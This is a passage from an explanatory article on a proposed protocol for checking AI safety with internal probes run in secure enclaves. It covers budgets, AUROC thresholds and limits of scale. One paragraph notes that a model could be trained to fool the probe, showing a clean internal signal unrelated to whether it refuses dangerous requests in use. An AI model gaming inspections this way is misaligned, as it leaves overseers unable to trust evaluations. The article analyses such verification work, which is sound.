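5. The two sides fix the computing budget beforehand, for instance at one day's use of a single advanced chip, which limits both the cost and the scope for fishing.
6. The evaluator publishes the outcome, including any failure.

The minimum standard for the probe is less strict than it sounds. Seth and Sankarapu ask for a score of 0.95 on a measure called AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. If the probe's readings for the two kinds of case follow bell curves of equal width, a probe that scores exactly 0.95 and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of negative cases catches only half of the positive ones. The experiments they took the figure from had much better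 scores, from 0.96 to 0.999.

A developer could also train a model to pass the inspection. The model might produce a clear internal signal for dangerous requests that has little to do with whether it refuses them in use. Seth and Sankarapu ask for three kinds of evidence partly to make this harder, but they accept that it remains possible.

Model size is the more immediate obstacle. Enclaves can probably already handle probes and the smaller experiments on models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but the full set of experiments would slow the machines down too much for models with 405 billion or more. Comparing a model before and after safety training also requires the developer to bring the earlier version into the enclave, and that version is one of the things it least wants a rival to obtain.
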